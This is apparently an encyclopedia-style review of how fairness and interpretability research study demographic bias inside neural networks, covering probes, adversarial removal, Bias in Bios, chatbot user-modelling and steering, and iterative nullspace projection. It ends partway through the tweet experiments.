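# Demographic bias inside neural networks, and the contact it created between fairness and interpretability research

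## What fairness and interpretability researchers look for inside a network

Demographic bias in a neural network is a systematic difference in how the network describes or treats people according to characteristics such as gender, race or age. Researchers have mostly measured it by comparing the network's outputs for different groups. Since about 2018, some have also searched the network's internal computations, hoping to find where a bias arises and perhaps remove it there. This brought people who study discrimination into contact with people who study how neural networks work.

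### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The nurse said that", it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. This example comes from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (natural language processing), by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020). Their model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. The prompt doesn't state the nurse's gender, so the sevenfold difference reflects associations the model learned from its training text.

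The model reaches those numbers in steps. It first converts each word into a vector, here a list of several hundred numbers. Then it passes the four vectors through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small, a version of the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 altogether. As Barez, Wu and colleagues set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, each layer adds its results to what was already there:

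new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The numbers a model computes as it makes a prediction are its activations, and a neuron is one of these numbers. The prediction after "that" depends only on the final vector at the position of "that". The information that makes "she" more likely than "he" must therefore have come from the position of "nurse" through attention heads, the only components that move information between positions.

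A model seldom represents gender in a single neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) explains that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns spread over many neurons, especially directions.

In a toy model whose vectors have only two numbers, activations might average (3, 1) after sentences about women and (1, 1) after sentences about men. The difference, (2, 0), is a demographic direction that leads from the male average to the female one. If "The nurse said that" produces (2.7, 4), the first number is close to the female average, while the second may relate to hospitals or reported speech. Under the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, models encode some concepts as directions like this one, and under the strong form they encode all concepts this way. Barez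 and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, because several studies have found concepts that no single direction captures.

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations contain information about an attribute such as gender. The researcher collects activations from many sentences in which the gender of the person described is known, and trains a simple classifier on them. The classifier computes w · h + b, where h is the activation vector, and labels the person female if the result is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about gender that a linear rule can read, but the model may not use it. Vig and colleagues point out that such information can be present by coincidence, so a probe alone shows only a correlation. To find out whether the model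 uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model becomes less likely to produce "she".

A probe also finds only what its maker thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first, and it rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of entries from a large learned dictionary:

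h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current word. There are usually several times more features than numbers in h. In its standard form the training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

where ĥ is the rewritten vector. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. For the nurse sentence one might hope to find a feature for medical jobs and another for women. Their names come later, when a person or another model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and guesses what they share. The guess can be wrong, and Barez and colleagues caution that many features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

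### Protected attributes and harm

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic that a decision should not depend on. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) names race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status. The paper rejects "fairness through unawareness", which means withholding the attribute from the system, because other inputs often reveal it. For example, a biography with no pronouns may still mention a women's college. A network can therefore reconstruct gender in its activations even when no input states it, which is one reason researchers look for it there.

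Fairness researchers also distinguish allocational harm from representational harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes allocational harm as arising when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A hiring filter that passes over qualified women is an example. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. It includes stereotyping, as when a model associates nurses with women and doctors with men. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping, demeaning and erasure more precisely, and counts flattering generalisations about a group as stereotypes too.

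Researchers often justify work on stereotypes by the decisions that stereotypes might influence, but they seldom check whether that influence exists. Of the 146 papers on bias in NLP that Blodgett and colleagues examined, 30 listed allocational harm among their motives, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A difference in how likely a model is to produce "she" or "he" after "The nurse said that" does not by itself show that the model would treat job applicants differently by gender.

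### Measuring unequal treatment

For decisions, researchers have precise criteria. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that a system accepts an applicant, Y = 1 that the applicant is in fact qualified, and let A, which is 0 or 1, record the applicant's group. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal acceptance rates among the qualified:

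P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A system that accepts 54 of the qualified men, 27 of the qualified women and nobody else satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts 90% of the qualified people in each group. It violates statistical parity, because it accepts 54% of all the men but only 27% of all the women. Hardt and colleagues object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group, and that it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other as long as the acceptance rates match.

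Equal opportunity takes the recorded outcome as given, so it does not detect whether past discrimination kept women from becoming qualified. More generally, Hardt and colleagues prove that a test using only predictions, outcomes and group membership cannot distinguish some situations that people would intuitively judge differently. Activations offer evidence about how a network made a prediction, but they cannot show whether the recorded outcomes were just.

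De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, applied a measure close to equal opportunity to classifiers that choose among many professions. For gender g and profession y, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people of that gender and profession whom the classifier recognises as members of the profession:

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

TPR gap(g, y) = TPR(g, y) − TPR(other gender, y)

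Here Ŷ is the predicted profession, Y the true one and G the person's gender. If a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 male surgeons and 75 of 100 female surgeons, the gap for men is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. A gap of zero means the classifier satisfies equal opportunity for that profession.

Both fairness and interpretability researchers now use the dataset behind the measure, which is also called Bias in Bios. De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 professions, of which professor is the most common (118,400 biographies) and rapper the least (1,406). The first sentence of each biography states the profession, so the researchers removed it and used classifiers to predict the profession from the rest. They took each person's gender from the pronouns. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues,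 2020) uses a version with 393,423 biographies, because some of the pages were no longer online.

A simple classifier that uses only which words occur in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter relying on it would see a field even more male than the real one. The gaps generally favoured the majority gender in a profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". The gaps shrank but did not close, and classifiers trained to guess gender from the remaining text were still right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, on a sample where chance would give 50%.

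Predicting someone's current profession is a stand-in for hiring. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, defends such stand-ins. It uses the term "capability fairness" for equal, or justifiably different, performance across groups, and argues that tests of it are easier to build than tests of real-world outcomes and that gaps in performance can be expected to lead to harm later. The link to later harm is plausible for recruiting software but remains an assumption. The gender labels are a cruder simplification, because a binary taken from pronouns leaves out everyone who does not fit it, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge.

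### Different reasons to open the same model

Fairness researchers look inside a network for evidence of unequal treatment and for ways to remedy it. They want to know whether a classifier's decision about a surgeon depends on a gender direction, and whether removing that direction would narrow the gap in treatment without ruining the classifier. Blodgett and colleagues say such work should also state which behaviour harms whom, and why, and should engage with the people affected. By that standard, a direction in activation space matters little until someone connects it to how people are actually treated.

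Interpretability researchers want to know how a network produces its behaviour. To develop a method, they need a behaviour to test it on, and gender bias is a convenient one. They can measure it from the probabilities the network gives to "she" and "he", and they can replace "nurse" with "man" to get a matching sentence for comparison. Vig and colleagues call gender bias a case study for a general approach. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise present a general way of removing information from activations and test it mainly on bias. However, choosing a behaviour for convenience favours binary gender, which English pronouns mark, over attributes such as race, which are seldom explicit in text.

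The cases involve three research communities. Fairness researchers study discrimination and unequal treatment by automated systems, and their field includes the NLP bias research that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed. The NLP interpretability community is academic, centres on computational linguistics conferences, and has analysed the internals of language models since about 2016. The mechanistic interpretability community formed later, and many of its members took up the subject out of concern for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) attribute the split between the two interpretability communities largely to culture, since their methods overlap heavily. Some researchers belong to more than one community.

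Contact between fairness and interpretability researchers could be limited to downloading a dataset or borrowing a technique. In a lasting collaboration, researchers from both fields would write papers together more than once, meet at the same conferences and draw on the same funding. They would also credit the origin of the methods they adopted, which researchers do not always do. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input while setting chosen activations to the values they take on another. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed it to a 2022 paper, although Vig and colleagues and a second group had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

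The remaining sign is that results change practice in both fields. Fairness audits would start to include evidence from activations, and interpretability researchers would consider harm to people when choosing what to test. This sign deserves the most weight because a changed practice can continue after the co-authors stop working together.

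## Probes that read race, gender and age from a model's activations

Vocabulary and spelling can reveal a writer's age, gender or race, so a network can infer these attributes from text even when they are withheld. Around 2018 a popular remedy was adversarial training, which aims to remove information about a protected attribute from a network's activations. Elazar and Goldberg tested whether it worked in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018).

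### Hiding the author from the classifier

Their network had two main parts. An encoder turned a tweet into a vector h, and a classifier c used h to perform some task. To these they added an adversary, a second classifier that tried to predict the author's protected attribute z from the same vector. The parts trained together with opposed aims:

adversary: minimise L(adv(h), z)

encoder and classifier: minimise L(c(h), y) − λL(adv(h), z)

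Here L measures prediction error, y is the correct answer to the task, and λ sets the weight of the second aim. The minus sign rewards the encoder for producing vectors on which the adversary fails. An adversary that does no better than chance does not by itself show that the attribute is gone from the vectors.

After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier, the attacker, on its vectors instead of relying on the adversary's score. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, with one hidden layer, so it could find patterns that a linear probe would miss. They counted an attribute as leaked if the attacker predicted it better than chance on tweets outside its training data.

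Elazar and Goldberg found no public data on credit or hiring with the labels they needed, so they chose two harmless tasks. The network predicted whether an emoji removed from a tweet was positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time, both on the tasks and on the demographic labels. The gender and age labels covered 436 Twitter users and came from annotators who had consulted the users' LinkedIn profiles. The race labels came from a corpus that Su Lin Blodgett, later the first author of the critique of NLP bias research, had helped build. An algorithm had inferred these labels from each user's location and words. Elazar and Goldberg used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white users, so their race labels largely reflect dialect.

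| Task and attribute | Network trained to predict the attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in every case, but the attacker always did better. For gender, adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy by less than two points. This is probably because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains, whereas the attacker can train on a fixed encoder for as long as necessary. Larger adversaries and heavier weighting helped only in some settings. Using five adversaries at once reduced the leakage of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. Leakage was also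 worse when the data were unbalanced, as real data usually are. Without an adversary, the attacker recovered race 73.5% of the time when 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class came from one racial group and 80% of those in the other class came from the other group.

These attackers may have learned quirks of one collection of tweets. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the gender and age experiments, with Elazar as a co-author, then tested the trained attackers on text from other sources. On held-out tweets from the original collection, the attackers still beat chance after the network's adversarial training, scoring 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, every score fell between 48% and 51% except age in blogs, at 55.1%. Attackers trained on the network without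 an adversary did no better on new text, although they had recovered age from the original collection 67.9% of the time. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the leakage reflected accidental patterns in one sample and would not bias the network's decisions on new ones.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported for gender and age, but the second half goes further than the evidence. An attacker trained on tweets can fail on hotel reviews simply because reviews produce different activations, and a new attacker trained on reviews might have succeeded. Barrett and colleagues also left out race, where the leakage had been largest. Elazar and Goldberg had checked race on 166,000 fresh tweets, and the attacker's accuracy rose slightly, to 59.7%. But those tweets came from the same corpus, and an algorithm had derived their labels partly from their wording.

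Neither paper restored confidence in adversarial training. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on debiasing without demographic labels, cites the 2018 warning and reports that adversarial training was unstable in early trials. It instead compares its method with newer ways of removing an attribute. The first of these was iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and Goldberg helped to develop. Both worked on NLP at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and Goldberg was also at the Allen Institute for AI. Barrett and three of her co-authors were at the University of Copenhagen. These NLP researchers took up a fairness problem, and the main thing they got from bias research was Blodgett's data.

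### Internal bias and harm in applications

While these researchers argued about whether an attribute was still there, others asked whether bias inside a model had much to do with unfair results. Papers in this area call a measure taken on a model's internal vectors intrinsic, and a measure of how a finished application treats different groups extrinsic. The TPR gap is extrinsic. The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which researchers designed for word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. For a word w and two lists of words A and B, such as male and female terms, it computes

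s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

The test then compares these scores for, say, career words and family words. If career words lie closer to male terms and family words to female ones, the embedding counts as biased.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether applications are more biased when their embeddings have worse WEAT scores. They made English and Spanish embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the balance of the training text or by moving the vectors after training. They then used each version to build systems for hate speech detection and coreference resolution, and measured the gaps in performance between groups. Coreference resolution means working out whom a pronoun refers to, and a biased system may get this wrong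 by assuming that a farmer must be "he". Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation that held in all conditions. The correlation was moderately positive for coreference with one type of embedding, and negative in some other conditions. They counted 34 papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence-level version, and advised researchers to measure bias in applications directly.

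Part of the mismatch came from comparing different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. It found moderate to high correlations for coreference but hardly any for hate speech. Even where the correlation was strong, a WEAT score of zero did not guarantee a fair application, because an embedding with that score still led to a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

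WEAT is a crude measure, and a probe might do better. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They worked in the opposite direction, reducing bias in the application first and then examining the model's internal representations. They mainly used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, which they trained further to predict professions in Bias in Bios.

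A probe's accuracy can mislead, since a probe with enough examples may memorise them. Orgad and colleagues therefore measured how efficiently a probe could encode the gender labels, using a technique by Voita and Titov. Imagine sending someone the gender labels of n biographies when they already have the activations. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. With a probe, you send the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p then costs −log₂ p bits, which is close to nothing when the probe is confident and right. Adding up the bits gives

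compression = n / (total bits sent)

If the labels of 1,000 biographies take 250 bits, the compression is 4. High compression means a probe can extract gender confidently from few examples.

The researchers changed the training data in three ways. Oversampling repeats biographies, and subsampling discards them, until each profession has as many women as men. Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words. For each version, they computed the correlation across professions between the TPR gap and the share of women in the profession. A correlation near 1 means the classifier's errors closely follow existing gender imbalances. Finally, they froze the language model and retrained only the last layer, which picks the profession, on the original data.

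| Training data | Compression | Correlation at first | Correlation after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Retraining the last layer undid most of the improvement from subsampling. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing, because the last layer had learned to treat the genders more evenly while gender remained almost as easy to extract from the activations below. This matters because people often take a language model that someone else has debiased and fit a new last layer for their own purpose. High compression is a sign that the bias may return when they do.

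Compression did less well as a measure of present unfairness. Scrubbing made gender by far the hardest to extract but only lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.70, though some other fairness measures improved more. Across all versions, compression explained about 5% of the variation in this correlation before the retraining and 30% afterwards. It did much better in coreference resolution, where it explained 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences. The contextual successor to WEAT explained 25% of that variation, and almost none in profession prediction.

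In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), Orgad and Belinkov, two of the three researchers, measured compression for the same profession classifiers on sentences from the coreference test instead of the biographies. The r² between compression and one of the fairness measures fell from 0.567 to 0.025. So a probe can provide information about an application's bias if it reads the activations that the application produces, but may provide none if it reads others. A third of the 36 papers on reducing gender bias that they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures. The problem has continued beyond word embeddings. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), in its literature review, lists disagreement between intrinsic measures, and internal improvements that leave behaviour unchanged, among the field's recurring difficulties.

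Goldfarb-Tarrant, at the University of Edinburgh, had led the work showing that WEAT, an earlier internal measure, was an unreliable guide to bias in applications. In the 2022 paper, Goldfarb-Tarrant helped to test a new internal measure with Orgad and Belinkov, who were at the Technion in Israel. Belinkov specialised in probing and had also worked on causal mediation with Vig. The 2022 paper used a dataset and a set of criteria from fairness research to test a probe from interpretability research.

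### A chatbot's picture of its user

Bias in Bios concerns people described in a text, but a chatbot may also infer what kind of person its user is and adjust its answers accordingly. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the user inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta.

The researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes were known. No suitable dataset existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate 13,900 conversations by role-playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To read an attribute, they appended a phrase such as "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the phrase. On held-out conversations, the best probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender,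 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

They trained a second set, the control probes, on activations at the end of the user's own message. To steer the chatbot, they added a multiple of a control probe's weight vector to the activations in ten of the layers while it wrote its answer:

new activation = old activation + N × v

where v is the probe's direction and N, the strength, was 8. For each attribute they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and steered the chatbot towards opposite groups. GPT-4 then had to say which answer belonged to which group. It succeeded for 93% of the gender questions and for 97% to 100% on the other attributes. In one case the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers had steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that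 no direct flights existed.

The team built these probes into a chat interface called TalkTuner. A panel beside the conversation showed the current estimate for each attribute with a percentage, and users could fix an attribute at a chosen value and get a new answer. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

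Nearly half of the participants discovered biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set the socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day one. Three found that the chatbot gave fuller answers when it classified them as men. Most participants wanted to keep the panel, though five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them and seven worried about privacy. Most of the participants were students or researchers, so the study is weak evidence of how other people would react. The researchers say they had not expected the shortened itinerary, which shows that users can find biases that specialists had not thought to test.

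The probes' high accuracy is limited evidence that the chatbot forms a picture of its user. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same invented conversations, without any language model. Its accuracy was between 92% and 98%, and none of the published reading probes did clearly better. The role-played users had instructions to reflect their attribute, so their messages revealed it. Chen and colleagues had taken the rise in accuracy in later layers as a sign that the probes were not merely picking up the raw text, but probes that do no better than word counts cannot establish this. Garg's result leaves open whether the chatbot forms a picture of its user, and it does not affect the evidence from the steering experiments.

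Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had already raised a related objection. They argued that nobody could separate the effect of a stereotype from that of a plain statement, because the invented users often revealed themselves through stereotypes. They wrote 14,000 conversations from templates that controlled both. A user either stated a group at the start ("I am a 16-year-old") or did not, and then asked for advice about neutral things, such as bread, or stereotypical ones, such as miso soup for Asian users. They trained their probes only on the opening statements, with an extra class for "no information", and applied them to three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

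Stereotypical topics strongly affected the probes' predictions. For users who had not stated their race, the probe on Gemma chose "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics and in 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When a user stated a gender and then discussed things associated with another, the probe on Llama chose the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. When asked outright for the user's race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect questions sometimes revealed the stereotype. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about "my culture". An audit that used only direct questions would have missed this.

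The probe may not be detecting a belief about the user. Talk of miso soup may activate a direction for Asian things in general, without the model having concluded anything about the person. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) gives some support to this doubt. Probes trained on explicit cues, as in the work of Neplenbroek and colleagues, did not recover the impressions that models formed in natural conversation, while probes trained on those impressions worked better on both kinds of text. With real users, the signal seems weaker but present. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained linear probes on conversations with people who had disclosed their demographics. In some of the later layers, these probes generally did better than guessing at random or always guessing the most common answer.

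These teams came to the subject from different fields. Chen's team, based at Harvard, combined interpretability with interface design, and two of its members, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, were also at Google Research. Some of its funding came from sources concerned with AI safety, including OpenAI's Superalignment grants and Open Philanthropy. Neplenbroek and Fernández, at the University of Amsterdam, and Bisazza, at Groningen, worked in computational linguistics and had Dutch and European research funding. They reused the Harvard team's prompt and steering code and criticised its data, but the two teams did not write anything together.

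### From readable to used

Elazar and Goldberg inferred from their attackers that text classifiers probably base decisions on demographic attributes. That does not follow. Suppose a layer has activations of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and only h₁ differs between women and men. A final classifier computes

score = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + b

If u₁ is zero, gender has no effect on the score, even though a probe can read it perfectly from h₁. More generally, moving the activations a distance α along a demographic direction g changes the score of a linear classifier with weights u by α(u · g). Probe accuracy depends on how far apart the groups lie along g, not on u.

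Orgad and colleagues found a case of this in a real model. They froze the pretrained RoBERTa and trained only a final layer on the subsampled biographies. Gender was easier to extract from this RoBERTa, with a compression of 10.12, than from any of the versions trained further. Yet the correlation between TPR gaps and the share of women was only 0.15. They also probed a RoBERTa with random weights and got a compression of 5.61, higher than for the model trained on the original biographies. Presumably the pronouns in the text produce detectable differences in the activations whatever the weights are.

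If no classifier of any kind can recover an attribute from the activations, later layers cannot use it. Elazar and Goldberg prove that in their balanced setting such a network satisfies both statistical parity and equal opportunity. Their experiments show that it is hard to train one.

To test whether a profession classifier uses gender, one could move the activations of a woman's biography along the gender direction by the average difference between the groups, and check whether "surgeon" becomes more likely. An equally large move in a random direction should have less effect; otherwise the disturbance alone may explain the change. Amnesic probing instead removes the attribute and checks whether predictions change. Causal mediation analysis locates the components that carry the effect. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that altering the gender information in a small language model's vectors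 for input words changed the bias in the model's later behaviour.

Steering a chatbot is an experiment of this type and gives better evidence than any accuracy figure, but a strong enough push can make a model's answers mention a group they would otherwise have left out. As Neplenbroek and colleagues raised the steering strength, answers mentioned the user's group more and more, until they consisted of nothing else. Unless the push stays within the range of ordinary activations, steering shows only that a direction can influence the output, not that it normally does.

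The best direction for reading an attribute from a model's activations is not necessarily the best one for controlling the model. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the reading probes were slightly more accurate than the control probes, but steering with them worked less well, succeeding 80% of the time for gender compared with 93% for the control probes. Neplenbroek and colleagues could steer a model back to the group a user had stated, and the model then gave that group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations. When they instead steered towards "no information" to stop the model from assuming anything, its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

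The most natural evidence that the chatbot uses the information probes read came from a man in the TalkTuner study. He had not mentioned his gender, but the panel showed him as female and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Although the probe got his gender wrong, its output matched how the chatbot was treating him. Chen and colleagues saw this several times without altering the activations. This is still a correlation, since the same words could have influenced both the panel and the suggestions, but given the steering results, the more plausible explanation is that the chatbot was using the information.

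A model can use a person's gender without harming them. This participant did not object to advice that depended on gender, and would have welcomed stereotypical suggestions for men. The participants who got fuller answers as men had a stronger complaint, because the chatbot was giving women a worse service. Researchers can intervene on activations to show that gender changed the answers in both cases, but to decide which change is unfair, they have to ask what the users needed and what they received.

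## Iterative nullspace projection and the removal of gender from text representations

If a classifier treats women worse because its activations encode their gender, one remedy is to remove that information from the activations. This is called concept erasure, which means changing activations so that a chosen property can no longer be predicted from them. The best-known early attempt removed a single direction from word embeddings.

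### A gender direction chosen by hand

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a public embedding trained on Google News, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Simple arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies, such as completing "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen". The same arithmetic also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

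To find a gender direction, they chose ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", computed the difference between the vectors in each pair, and took the one direction that best summarised the ten differences. Call it g, with length 1. From every word that is not gendered by definition, they subtracted the part that lay along g:

new vector = v − (v · g) g

They then rescaled the result to length 1 and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that neutral words like "babysit" were equally close to both. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

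Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could also be indirect. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because "receptionist" and "softball" both had female associations. They reported promising examples of reduced indirect bias but had no ground truth to measure the reduction against.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the indirect bias remained after debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it could still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". When an algorithm sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters without labels, the clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words could still predict the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down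 from 98.3%. Subtracting one direction changes most distances between neutral words very little, so words that had clustered by gender stayed together. A system for sorting CVs could learn to use these associations to favour men.

### Train, project, repeat

Gonen and Goldberg then worked with Ravfogel, Elazar and Twiton on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns gender directions from labelled examples, so researchers don't have to specify them by hand.

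INLP begins by training a linear probe for gender and scaling its weight vector w to length 1. The vectors x for which w · x = 0 make up this classifier's nullspace. To project x onto the nullspace, one subtracts the part of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − (w · x) w

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then w · x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and

x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

As a check, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. The result is zero for every projected vector, so this classifier now makes the same guess about everyone. The point x′ is also the closest point to x in the nullspace, so no smaller change to x would have reached it.

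INLP uses the 2016 formula with w in place of g, but applies it repeatedly. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a new classifier can usually still find gender after one projection, so INLP trains one on the projected vectors, projects again, and continues until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender. The vectors are then linearly guarded. The projections combine into a single matrix P, which one can apply to any new vector. For a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension.

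Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe, another widely used word embedding. They labelled 7,500 words as male-biased, 7,500 as female-biased and 7,500 as neutral according to the difference between "he" and "she", and ran 35 rounds of INLP. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two genders apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, about what guessing would give. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing the ten hand-picked directions from 2016 left it at 80.7%.

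INLP also removed the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, because INLP removes only the information that a linear classifier can find. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its neighbours with a gender bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, so the complaint about "nurse" and "receptionist" still largely applied.

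INLP did little harm to the rest of the embedding. On one test of word similarity, the embedding's agreement with human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489, a rise the researchers could not explain. First names did change, however. For example, the nearest neighbour of "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson".

### Biographies and tweets

To make a classifier fairer, Ravfogel and colleagues apply the projection P to the activations just before the final layer and retrain only that layer. The retrained layer's input then contains no linear trace of gender, at least across the dataset as a whole, unlike in the debiased models of Orgad and colleagues.

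On Bias in Bios, they tried three ways of turning a biography into a vector: counting its words, adding up FastText word embeddings, and using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They summarised the TPR gaps of the 28 professions by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight.

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
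|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| FastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

With BERT, the gap roughly halved and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in a profession fell from 0.883 to 0.470, even though the biographies still contained names and pronouns. With FastText, the correlation fell to 0.425, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues had reported 0.71 for word vectors after deleting names and pronouns from the text. In the word-count version, where each weight belongs to one word, the weights for "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most. The weights for "English" and "specializes" were also among those that changed most, so INLP was removing some information with no obvious connection to gender.

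The tweets came from the collection that Elazar and Goldberg had used for their attacks on adversarial training. The classifier had to predict sentiment, and the researchers varied how closely race correlated with sentiment. At a ratio of 0.8, for example, 80% of the positive tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the negative ones were in Standard American English.

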